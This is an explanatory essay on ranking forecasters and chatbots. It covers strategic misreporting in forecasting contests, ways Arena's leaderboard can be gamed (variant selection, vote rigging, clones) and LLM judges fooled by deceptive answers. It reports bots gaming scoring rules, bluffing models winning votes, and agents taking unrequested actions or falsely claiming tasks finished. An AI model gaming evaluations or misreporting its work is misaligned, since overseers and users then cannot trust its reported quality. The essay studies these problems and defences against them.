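If the decision-maker goes first, even this exception disappears. The adviser may know that she was wrong to reject a project, but he can't prove it, since nobody sees what the project would have paid. Babichenko shows that this problem extends beyond scoring tests. Suppose the decision-maker has a signal that is right three quarters of the time, and always follows it. One adviser knows nothing of his own. Another sees the same signal and also learns the true result of every project she is about to reject. The second adviser is better informed than the decision-maker,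 but his extra knowledge only concerns results that she will never see. The ignorant adviser can invent such knowledge at random and so imitate anything the informed one does to prove himself. So a test that leads the decision-maker to make her best choices can't also identify the better-informed agent. It is an open question whether more general tests can do so when she makes worse choices.

Alice has simpler remedies if she can change the task. She could let the agents take turns as decision-maker, then pick the one who gets better results. Or she could ask both to forecast the result of the option the decision-maker takes, then pick the one with the smaller average squared error. If the adviser doesn't know in advance which option that will be, he gives a forecast for each. Comparing forecasts works because one visible result is again evidence about both agents. Babichenko adds that astute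 politicians often prefer to talk about what would have happened under policies nobody tried.

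## Does competing for rank distort honest forecasts?

Comparing two forecasters' scores cancels out the effect of question difficulty, which testing a single forecaster can't do. But forecasters who only want to finish first, rather than score well, may improve their chances by announcing probabilities they don't believe.

### What ranking is good for

Economists found the same trade-off in how workers are paid. Suppose two salespeople work in the same market, and a boom brings each 20 extra sales. Paying them per sale rewards both for the boom, but paying them for the difference between their sales doesn't, because the extra 20 cancel. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, argued that comparing workers is useful only because it extracts information in this way, and that "competition per se is worthless". If the two salespeople worked in unrelated markets, the comparison would only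 make each one's pay depend on the other's luck.

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, showed that prizes for rank can motivate workers as efficiently as pay for individual output, provided the workers don't mind risk. But tournaments also lead weaker workers to try to get into firms meant for stronger ones. If the employer knows everyone's ability in advance, handicaps can solve this problem.

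Forecasting contests benefit from comparison too. Metaculus uses a Peer score, which is the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* gives the example of a forecaster who has earned 600 Peer points on 30 questions, and 1,200 points on a scale that compares her with chance. Metaculus then adds five questions as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Her score against chance rises to 1,700, but her Peer total stays at 600 because everyone else gets the easy questions right too.

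A salesperson who wants to win a tournament has to sell more. A forecaster can also try to win by changing what he says.

### Winning with a worse forecast

Suppose ten forecasters all know that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. Alice gives a prize for the best Brier score and breaks ties at random. If everyone says 70%, each has a 10% chance of winning. If Bob says 100% and the other nine stay honest, he wins whenever it rains, which raises his chance of winning to 70% even though his expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30.

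Bob didn't have to go that far, since 71% would also have won whenever it rained. But each rival has the same reason to forecast slightly higher than the rest. If the other nine all forecast 100%, Bob does better with a lower number, which wins if it stays dry. That gives him a 30% chance of winning, compared with 10% if he joins the tie.

The best forecaster may have no chance of winning if she is honest. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a 50% chance and three forecasters say 50%, 90% and 10%. The second wins if the event happens, and the third wins if it doesn't. The first can win only by saying a number above 90% or below 10%, and saying 0% or 100% gives her a 50% chance of winning.

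Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied two forecasters who care partly about a proper score and partly about beating each other. They found that a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate toward 0% or 100%, even if the rival is honest. Forecasters whose real beliefs are well calibrated can therefore look overconfident. Anyone who uses their forecasts needs to correct for this, which requires some idea of how much the forecasters care about winning.

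Some contestants deliberately distort their forecasts to improve their rank. The website Kaggle runs an annual contest to predict American college basketball games. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) quote the 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, who modeled both the games and his competitors' likely entries. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

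### Do more questions restore honesty?

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a forecaster who is far better than the rest has a reason to move her forecasts toward theirs, however many questions there are. Many organizers wrongly assume that asking enough questions always removes the incentive to misreport.

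In one example, the chance of rain is 90% on half the days and 10% on the other half, and only Carol knows which days are which. Her rivals always say 50%. If she forecasts honestly, she has the best Brier score as long as the less likely weather occurs on fewer than 30% of days. If she says 70% and 30% instead, she wins as long as it occurs on fewer than 40%. Over 16 days, this cuts her chance of losing from about 1.7% to 0.05%. Her expected score worsens from 0.09 to 0.13, but it is still well ahead of her rivals' 0.25. Monroe and colleagues compare her to a basketball team that runs down the clock when it is ahead, while the losing team tries more three-point shots.

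Alice still picks the right forecaster here, but the forecasts she gets are off by 20 percentage points every day. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that choosing the highest scorer generally identifies the best forecaster in at least one equilibrium, even when contestants don't report their true beliefs. Distorted forecasts are a bigger problem for someone who wants to use the probabilities than for someone who only wants to hire the best forecaster.

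Two forecasters stay roughly honest if each thinks the contest is close and is unsure what the other will say. A slightly better score then raises the chance of winning by about the same amount whatever the total is, so maximizing the expected score nearly maximizes the chance of winning. If one forecaster is more skilled, this eventually stops being true, because a long contest leaves the weaker one far behind. With many good forecasters, each has to beat the luckiest of the others, which again rewards exaggeration.

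### Why a long test between two forecasters suffers less

If the prize goes to the top score, a tiny lead wins as much as a huge one, so a gamble that usually wins by a little can be worth taking even if it sometimes loses by a lot. The likelihood test accounts for the size of the lead if Alice waits for a large lead before she decides.

Suppose the chance of rain is 70% every day, and Carol forecasts 70% while Bob forecasts 100%. Bob has a 70% chance of being ahead after one day, but only by 1.4 to 1. He stays ahead for ten days only if it rains on all of them, which has a 2.8% chance, and the first dry day reduces his product of probabilities to zero for good. Even if he takes smaller gambles, his chance of ever leading an honest Carol by 20 to 1 is at most 5%, and if he falls behind by 100 to 1, his chance of ever catching up is at most 1%.

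With more rivals, it is more likely that one of them gets lucky, but Alice can compensate by demanding a larger lead. If there are 100 bluffing rivals, demanding a lead of 2,000 to 1 again keeps the chance that any of them gets that far ahead of Carol to 5%. Building a lead of 2,000 to 1 over a given rival takes Carol only about two and a half times as long as building one of 20 to 1, because the logarithm of her lead grows steadily.

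Carol is still tempted to hedge under the likelihood test. In the climate with 90% and 10% days, her honest forecasts beat a rival who says 50% only if the less likely weather comes on fewer than about 27% of days. If she says 70% and 30% instead, she wins as long as it comes on fewer than about 40% of days. The test is therefore better at helping Alice choose a forecaster than at keeping the forecasts honest.

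### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest that picks its winner without randomness cannot always make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can announce infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest forecasts must do just as well as honest ones.

Their solution is to make each forecaster's chance of winning rise in proportion to a proper score. With *n* forecasters and one question, each one wins with probability

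1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. These probabilities are never negative and add up to 1. The idea of measuring each forecaster against the others' average comes from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of probabilities using competitive scoring rules*, who used it to set payments. Since Bob can't change the others' scores, he maximizes his chance of winning by maximizing his own expected score, which means telling the truth. In the example with nine honest rivals, saying 100% now lowers his chance from 10% to about 9.1%.

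The drawback is that no forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so a perfect forecaster among ten wins at most 20% of the time. With many independent questions, Alice can hold one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most. This eventually finds the best forecaster, but slowly, because among 100 forecasters a perfect one wins at most 2% of the lotteries and a hopeless one may win nearly 1%.

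Frongillo and colleagues hold a single lottery at the end. Alice adds up each forecaster's scores and picks a winner with probability proportional to

e<sup>η × total score</sup>,

where η is a small number. One question then changes a forecaster's chance of winning by very little, and almost in proportion to the score on that question. The best policy is therefore nearly honest: any forecast that differs from the forecaster's belief by more than 4η is certain to be a worse choice than some other forecast. If η is 0.0025, the limit is one percentage point. But a forecaster then needs a lead of about 1,200 points, at no more than one point per question, to be 20 times as likely to win as a rival.

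The proofs by Frongillo and colleagues show that each of the following numbers of questions is enough to ensure, with 95% probability, that the winner's average squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's.

| Method | 100 forecasters | 10,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score, if everyone is honest | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| One lottery per question | 444,000 | 68 million |
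| One lottery at the end | 166,000 | 258,000 |

These guarantees cover the worst case, so fewer questions may be enough in practice. The single lottery needs far fewer questions when the field is large, because the number required grows with the logarithm of the number of forecasters. Still, the 2017 Kaggle contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no questions, far too few for either lottery's guarantee. Organizers also have to explain why the top scorer may not get the prize. Monroe and colleagues report that contests rarely use either repair.

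### Protecting a reputation

A forecaster who starts with a better reputation may try to make the comparison less informative. *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2023) models two experts who each say which of two equally likely states is true. Each expert is either wise and knows the answer, or ordinary and has a signal that is only probably right. The evaluator hears both experts and sometimes learns the truth. Each expert wants to look wise compared with the other.

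Suppose the evaluator initially believes that the stronger expert is wise with 80% probability and the weaker one with 20%, and that an ordinary expert's signal is right three quarters of the time. If the evaluator trusts both to report honestly and never learns the truth, the two probabilities change as follows.

| | Stronger expert is wise | Weaker expert is wise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 83% | 25% | 58 points |
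| They disagree | 70% | 4% | 65 points |

Disagreement hurts both experts, but it hurts the weaker one more, because the evaluator mostly blames her. The stronger expert expects her rival to have received the same signal, so she can create a disagreement by contradicting her own signal. A more accurate signal can increase the temptation to misreport, since it helps her predict what the rival will say.

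Competing for rank distorts honest forecasts only if the experts' reputations are far apart and the evaluator is unlikely to learn the truth. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez find no distortion between experts with equal reputations, and when each expert cares only about her own reputation, honesty is always an equilibrium. In a weather forecasting contest, the evaluator would soon see what the weather was and could detect a dishonest forecast by the stronger expert. The risk of distortion is greater where a judge has to decide without an outcome to check the forecasts against.

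### How AI forecasting contests score their entrants

Metaculus's contests for AI bots score entrants relative to each other. Each forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their total Peer score, and a negative total earns nothing. Metaculus's *Scores FAQ* calls this "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. Squaring rewards risk, because the expected square of a total is the square of its expected value plus its variance. But as the number of questions grows, the squared expected value grows much faster than the variance. For the winning bot in spring 2026, which had 5,442 points, the variance was only about 1% of the expected square. A bot with a total near zero has more reason to gamble, because it can't lose money.

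Before March 2024, Metaculus used a steeper formula, which gave the best forecaster an average of 41% of the prize money in a set of past tournaments. The squared Peer score would have given them 21%. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, had criticized Metaculus tournaments for encouraging people to distort their probabilities to reach the few paid places.

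Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with its professional forecasters by taking 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. On yes-or-no questions, adding up these scores gives exactly the likelihood test. According to *FutureEval spring results*, the bots averaged −2.51 on 63 such questions, so the professionals led by about 5 to 1, well short of 20 to 1. Over all 99 shared questions, the bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025 they had averaged −20.03.

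ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, adjusts for difficulty differently. Half its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and half from databases. On the market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the entrant's. It then converts the result to a scale on which 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. Entrants can therefore answer different questions and still get comparable scores, as long as their advantage over the market doesn't depend on how hard the questions are.

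In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI led the leaderboard. Statistical tests could not distinguish its accuracy, or that of entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, from that of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. But the superforecasters had made their last forecasts in 2024, on different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

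### Copied and distorted forecasts

ForecastBench shows entrants a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so they can copy it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that copying would have earned 70.9 points on market questions in August 2026, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Three quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher than a copier would have. The institute's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so most of their apparent skill came from the market.

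One anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. Dominus points out that this doesn't prove copying, since a good forecaster may agree with the market. Subtracting the market's score at least limits what a copier can gain. Of 527 entries with enough data, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due, and none did significantly better once the analysis allowed for running 527 tests. (That price was more recent than the one entrants saw.)

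Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying, but it has found another kind of gaming. Some questions ask for a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, but bots could originally assign probability to fractions as well. Some bots put all their probability on the whole numbers, producing what Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". This raised their scores without better predicting the number. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format that allows only whole numbers.

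Bot makers disagree about whether to push their models' probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. This might be a gamble to win, but it can also correct a model whose probabilities are too close to 50%. The forecasts alone don't reveal the motive, though a long record can show whether the adjustment made them more accurate.

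## How can an arena ranking be gamed?

Arena ranks chatbots by its visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Unlike weather forecasts, which are checked against weather the forecaster can't change, these votes can't be checked against a later event. A developer can influence them by tuning a model to please voters, and a voter who recognizes a model can vote for it regardless of what it wrote. A model's rating also depends on which other models are in the ranking.

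### From votes to ratings

Arena rates models with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each model has a rating *R*, and the chance that a voter prefers model *A* to model *B* is

1/(1 + 10<sup>(*R<sub>B</sub>* − *R<sub>A</sub>*)/400</sup>).

Two models with equal ratings each win half the votes between them. A model rated 15 points higher than its opponent wins about 52% of the votes, a 100-point lead wins 64%, and a 400-point lead wins 91%. These percentages depend only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 50 points to every rating would not change them.

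A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. At those ratings, the number of wins the formula predicts for each model equals the number it actually had. A model's rating therefore depends on which opponents it met and how many votes it won in total, but not on which of those opponents it beat. This does no harm as long as the formula is right, and Arena needs some shortcut of this kind because its votes are spread over so many pairs of models. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9.2 million votes in its main text ranking, or roughly 100 votes for each of about 91,000 pairs.

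Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, followed by 1,520 for second place, 1,501 for tenth and 1,493 for fifteenth. By the formula, the leader would win 51% of votes against the second model, 54% against the tenth and 55% against the fifteenth. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, would win 22% of votes against the leader.

Gaps this small are hard to measure. If a model's opponents are about as good as it is, its rating after *n* votes has a standard error of about 347/√*n* points. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes to list a model, and at 1,000 votes the standard error is about 11 points. Telling apart two models that are 7 points apart, with 95% confidence, would take about 9,400 votes on matches between them. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026) that the top two models in early September 2026 had 1,507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes and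 1,505 ± 4 from 72,099. The site advises readers to treat gaps within the margin of error as ties.

Arena also corrects for some voter biases. Since May 2026 it has counted votes from ordinary one-model chats that it converts into battles partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two biases in these votes. People favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias to the formula so the fit can attribute some votes to position or company instead of quality, but this method corrects only for biases that someone has thought to look for.

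### The company behind the ranking

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in 2025. It sells detailed analyses of visitors' feedback to AI developers and other businesses. Constantin reports that this service, launched in September 2025, was earning at a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026. In October 2026 investors put $200 million into the company at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

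Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks, which gives outsiders a good reason to want to check its results. The payments don't show that Arena favors these companies, and a ranking that nobody trusted would be worth little to them. Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check the method but can't recount all the votes.

Arena has also begun to measure problems that a preference vote can miss. Its Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, checks real AI agent sessions for actions the user didn't ask for, statements attributed to the wrong source, and false claims to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models ranked near the top of the first version, and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked sixth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

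In December 2026 Arena published a safety evaluation that scored models one at a time, which the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 described in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each request five times to each of 15 models whose weights anyone can download. The models worked in a sandbox without internet access, and other models graded the results. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, with rates from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

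These scores can have loopholes too. Until September 2026, Arena's Steerability score for agents measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it. Making more mistakes therefore gave a model more chances to earn credit, and a model that made none earned nothing. Arena now scores every turn that it can judge.

### Entering many variants and keeping the best

Because Arena shows developers the results of their private tests, they can release whichever variant did best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

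Choosing the highest-rated of many entries raises the score even if the entries are equally good. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, which corresponds to about 1,200 votes per variant. The highest rating among the 27 will on average be about two standard errors, or 20 points, too high. In November 2026, an extra 20 points would have lifted the model in fifteenth place to third.

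The table gives the average overstatement, in points, for other numbers of equally good variants and votes.

| Variants tested | 1,200 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 22 | 14 | 8 |

In its reply, Arena put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, not far from the 14 in the table. It also objected to a chart in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that showed private testing raising scores by more than 100 points, because the chart came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread. The objection is fair, since 27 equally good variants would produce a 100-point gain only if each rating rested on about 50 votes. But 11 points isn't negligible, since it was the gap between fifth and thirteenth place in November 2026.

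Another exchange concerned a model that received different scores when its developer entered it twice. Arena correctly answered that the scores, 1,069 ± 27 and 1,054 ± about 20, were compatible, so the difference was only noise. But a developer can exploit that noise by submitting many entries and picking the best. A margin of ±27 points corresponds to a standard error of about 14, so the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 28 points too high.

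Arena's stronger argument is that new votes reduce the effect of luck on a model's score. Suppose the chosen variant keeps the 1,200 votes that made it look 20 points too good. The average overstatement falls to 7.5 points after 2,000 new votes and to 2 points after 10,800. Since September 2025, Arena has marked an anonymously tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version. Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several private variants and withdraw them. But once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score.

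New votes don't help if voters really do prefer the chosen variant for reasons that have little to do with its knowledge. Digital Watch reported in *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* that the Llama 4 model Meta entered in the ranking came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labeled that model experimental and tuned it to appeal to voters. The public version, Llama 4 Maverick, lacked its expressive, emoji-filled replies. By November 2026, Maverick was in 260th place, 24 places below a version of GPT-4o from May 2024.

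Arena tightened its rules after this episode. A developer who wants a score at launch, before the full public release, must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. The April 30 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) for a public model under test, but the current rules no longer mention this option.

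### Learning what voters ask

Developers who test unreleased models also receive conversations from Arena, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues found that even a limited amount of extra Arena data could improve a model's results by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts. Arena replied that this figure is not evidence about scores in the real arena, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and a language model grades the answers. The figure doesn't estimate how many rating points the data would add, but the experiment does show that training on prompts from Arena's visitors can make a model much better at answering that kind of prompt, and developers who receive more conversations have more to train on.

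Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed proprietary models to voters more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. Arena acknowledged that it showed the best models more often, to give visitors a better experience, but denied favoring any developer. It also disputed the share of open models, which Singh and colleagues put at 8.8%. Arena put it at 40.9% because it included models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose training data are not. According to The Decoder, Singh and colleagues found that Arena had deactivated 205 of 243 models without explanation but had officially marked only 47 as retired. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly and now keeps a public list of them.

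Arena sees nothing wrong with developers using private tests to learn what people like. If the ranking is meant to show which chatbot the public enjoys, a model that has adapted to public taste deserves its higher rank. But the same adaptation misleads an evaluator looking for an informed system, because a system that bluffs can also adapt to public taste.

### Rigged votes

Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, but this only protects the ranking if voters can't tell which model wrote an answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) identified the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. In an offline simulation of the arena, an attacker with this ability needed about 1,000 votes to noticeably change the leaderboard by promoting one model or demoting its competitors.

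An attacker who voted only when the target model appeared couldn't use most visits, since a given model appeared in only about 1% of battles at the time. But Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that any vote can affect any model's rank, because Arena fits all the ratings together. Votes against one model, for example, make other models' past wins over it count for less. In simulations with 1.7 million real votes, Min and colleagues improved a model's rank with only hundreds of rigged votes.

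The formula gives similar numbers for a model with 27,000 votes against opponents about as good as itself. Each extra vote in its favor raises its rating by a little over a hundredth of a point, so about 560 such votes would raise it by 7 points, the gap between first and second place in November 2026. Those votes would equal about 0.006% of the 9.2 million votes in the whole ranking.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Arena's developers on defenses. Arena already had bot protection, limits on voting speed, and a way to detect malicious users, and it planned to add logins and further bot checks. It has since strengthened its filters. In July 2025 it was discarding about 10% of votes because they came from heavily repeated prompts, and just under 4% because the user had tried to find out which model was answering. In September 2025 it began removing votes from people with statistically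 abnormal voting patterns. These measures make an attack harder, but a filter can only catch votes that look unusual, and honest voters disagree so much that dishonest votes may not stand out.

Even when nobody games a ranking, the top place may depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the votes with the most influence on a ranking. In one set of about 57,000 Arena votes, removing two changed which model came first. In MT-bench, a smaller collection of comparisons with expert judges and carefully written prompts, it took about 3% of the votes. This shows how close to a tie the top models were, which readers can also see from the margins of error. It isn't a way to attack a ranking, because outsiders can't delete votes.

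### Cycles and clones

All this assumes that one number per model is enough to predict which model beats which. Suppose three chatbots, called Rock, Paper and Scissors, are good at different things, and voters always agree on how good each answer is.

| Prompts about | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Rock | Scissors | Paper |
| Medicine | Scissors | Paper | Rock |
| Stories | Paper | Rock | Scissors |

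If each topic makes up a third of the prompts, Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper, and Paper beats Rock, each two times out of three. Each chatbot wins half its battles overall, so all three get the same rating, and the formula wrongly predicts a 50% chance of winning for every pair. Nobody could discover this error from the ratings.

Now the developer of Scissors enters copies of it under other names. Rock's rating rises because Rock usually beats the copies, and Paper's falls because Paper usually loses to them. The next table shows the fitted ratings if every pair has the same number of battles and Scissors stays at 1,500.

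| Copies of Scissors in the ranking | Rock | Scissors | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 1,529 | 1,500 | 1,471 |
| 5 | 1,568 | 1,500 | 1,432 |

With five copies of Scissors in the arena, the formula predicts that Rock will beat Paper 69% of the time, even though Rock still loses to Paper two times out of three. None of the chatbots has changed, and nobody has voted dishonestly.

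If the Bradley-Terry formula held exactly, clones would add data without changing the true ratings. Clones can distort the ratings when the votes contain cycles or other patterns that the formula can't express. Arena reweights votes so that a model doesn't count more just because it has been in more battles, and according to its rules, this keeps the scores unbiased however it selects the models. But reweighting doesn't prevent the distortion from clones, because every pair in the example already counts equally.

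Finding out how strong such cycles are at the top of the real ranking would require measuring them pair by pair. Closely related models are common there. Eight of the top fifteen models in November 2026 came from Anthropic, including two settings of Claude Opus 4.6 and two of Claude Opus 4.7. A developer can fill the ranking with near-copies without intending to game it, simply by releasing frequent updates.

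Having more prompts on one topic than on others can distort the ranking too. If 60% of the prompts are about code and the other two topics get 20% each, Rock beats Scissors 80% of the time and Paper 60% of the time. Rock is then clearly first, but only because programmers visit the site more often.

### Nash averaging

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposes a rating that does not change when copies of a model are added. It is based on a game in which two players each choose a model, possibly at random, and try to pick one that beats the other's. The first player's payoff is the logarithm of the odds that their model wins, which is what a difference in ratings measures in the Bradley-Terry formula. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by choosing differently. If there are several equilibria, the paper uses the one that spreads the choices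 most evenly. A model's rating is its average payoff against an opponent who plays this equilibrium.

For Rock, Paper and Scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each with probability one third, and all three have a rating of zero. If there are five copies of Scissors, each copy gets one fifteenth, so Scissors still gets a third in total and all the ratings stay at zero. A fourth chatbot that lost to each of the others two times out of three would get a probability of zero and a rating of −120 on Arena's scale. Its developer could enter a hundred copies without affecting the other ratings.

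Nash averaging needs reliable results for individual pairs. If one model beats every other with just 51% of the votes, the equilibrium puts all its weight on that model, and the others' ratings depend only on their battles against it. With around 100 votes per pair, each of those ratings would have a standard error of about 35 points, more than the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. A small change in the votes could also change which model the others are measured against.

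Nash averaging also leaves the choice of prompts to the visitors. When 60% of the prompts are about code, Rock beats both its rivals, and Nash averaging ranks it first too. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a third player, who chooses the prompts. Its equilibrium is designed so that repeated prompts have no more influence on the ratings than repeated models do. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the protection against clones to games with any number of players, including games where one player's gain isn't another's loss.

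These guarantees apply fully to exact copies, but only approximately to two versions of Claude that differ slightly. The methods also treat each vote as a fair judgment of which answer was better, so they don't correct for a system that wins votes by bluffing.

### Opinions in place of outcomes

An arena can use the same mathematics that protects an informed forecaster. In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) decide which of two models voters prefer by placing imaginary bets on the votes. In a simple version, Bob starts with a stake of 1. Each vote for him multiplies it by 1.2, and each vote for Carol multiplies it by 0.8. If voters have no preference, the stake doesn't grow on average. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 5%, as in the casino argument, and the same limit holds if voters prefer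 Carol. Carol has her own stake, which rises with votes for her and falls with votes for Bob, and the first to reach 20 wins.

Each test can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If voters prefer one model 60% of the time, this takes about 150 votes on average. At 51%, it takes about 15,000, even with the best size of bet. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues need fewer votes because they choose prompts on which people are likely to have a clear preference, and adjust the stakes so that these prompts don't distort the result. In their experiments, they ranked models accurately with about 7% to 22% of the full number of evaluations.

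Suppose Carol is informed, Bob is bluffing, and voters prefer Bob's answers 60% of the time because they sound better. Bob wins the test after about 150 votes. The error guarantee still holds because voters do prefer him, and collecting more votes would only make the result more certain.

Bob couldn't have expected to gain on Carol in forecasting, because she knew the probabilities that the weather followed. In an arena, Carol's knowledge wins her votes only to the extent that voters can recognize a better answer, so the result on a medical question depends on how much the voters know about medicine.

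The forecasting theorems also assume that contestants can't influence the outcomes, but anyone with a browser can vote on Arena. The theorems' guarantee that the better-informed forecaster wins holds only if one of the contestants is informed, and no arena operator can ensure that.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, rather than performance on long and consequential tasks. That seems too harsh when the gap between models is large. The bottom of Arena's list in November 2026 consisted mostly of small models from 2023, such as LLaMA 13B and Dolly, and the models at the top clearly know more. Voters evidently do notice quality when models are several hundred points apart. But only 34 points separated the top fifteen, and a difference in style could easily outweigh a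 difference in knowledge within that range.

Arena has tried to get closer to expert judgment by selecting prompts. Since November 2025 it has published a separate ranking based on the 5.5% of prompts that show the most depth and specific knowledge, and it reports that this ranking separates the models more sharply. People who ask such questions may well know more about the subject than the average visitor, but they may also be asking because they don't know the answer.

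## Do judges resist tricks better when they see two answers?

Arena's voters always see two answers, but many evaluators have a judge score each answer on its own. Judges who see both answers are usually more accurate when nobody is cheating, but they are often easier to fool with an answer written to impress. People often confuse accuracy on ordinary answers with resistance to tricks.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, had the same language models judge ordinary and deceptive answers, both one at a time and in pairs. The ordinary answers came from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot replies that people had already compared. The deceptive ones came from LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't but looks better. When a judge scored answers one at a time, the answer it scored higher counted as its choice. The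 table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

| Judge | Ordinary answers, scored singly | Ordinary answers, compared | Deceptive answers, scored singly | Deceptive answers, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 61% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 67% | 78% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 68% | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 69% | 88% | 86% |

GPT-3.5 did worse than chance when it compared a deceptive answer with a good one. GPT-4o lost only two points, so the format may do little harm to a capable judge's performance. Part of the reversal may also come from a slight difference in scoring methods. On ordinary answers, Jeong and colleagues used the score that the judge stated, so two answers could easily tie. On deceptive ones, they calculated finer scores from the judge's probabilities for each number.

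### The case for comparing

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to measure qualities that have no natural unit, such as the seriousness of a crime, by asking people only which of two was worse. Nobody has to agree on what "7 out of 10" means. In his model, the chance that a judge prefers answer *A* to answer *B* is

Φ((*q<sub>A</sub>* − *q<sub>B</sub>*)/σ),

where *q* is an answer's true quality, σ is the size of the judge's random error when comparing, and Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability.

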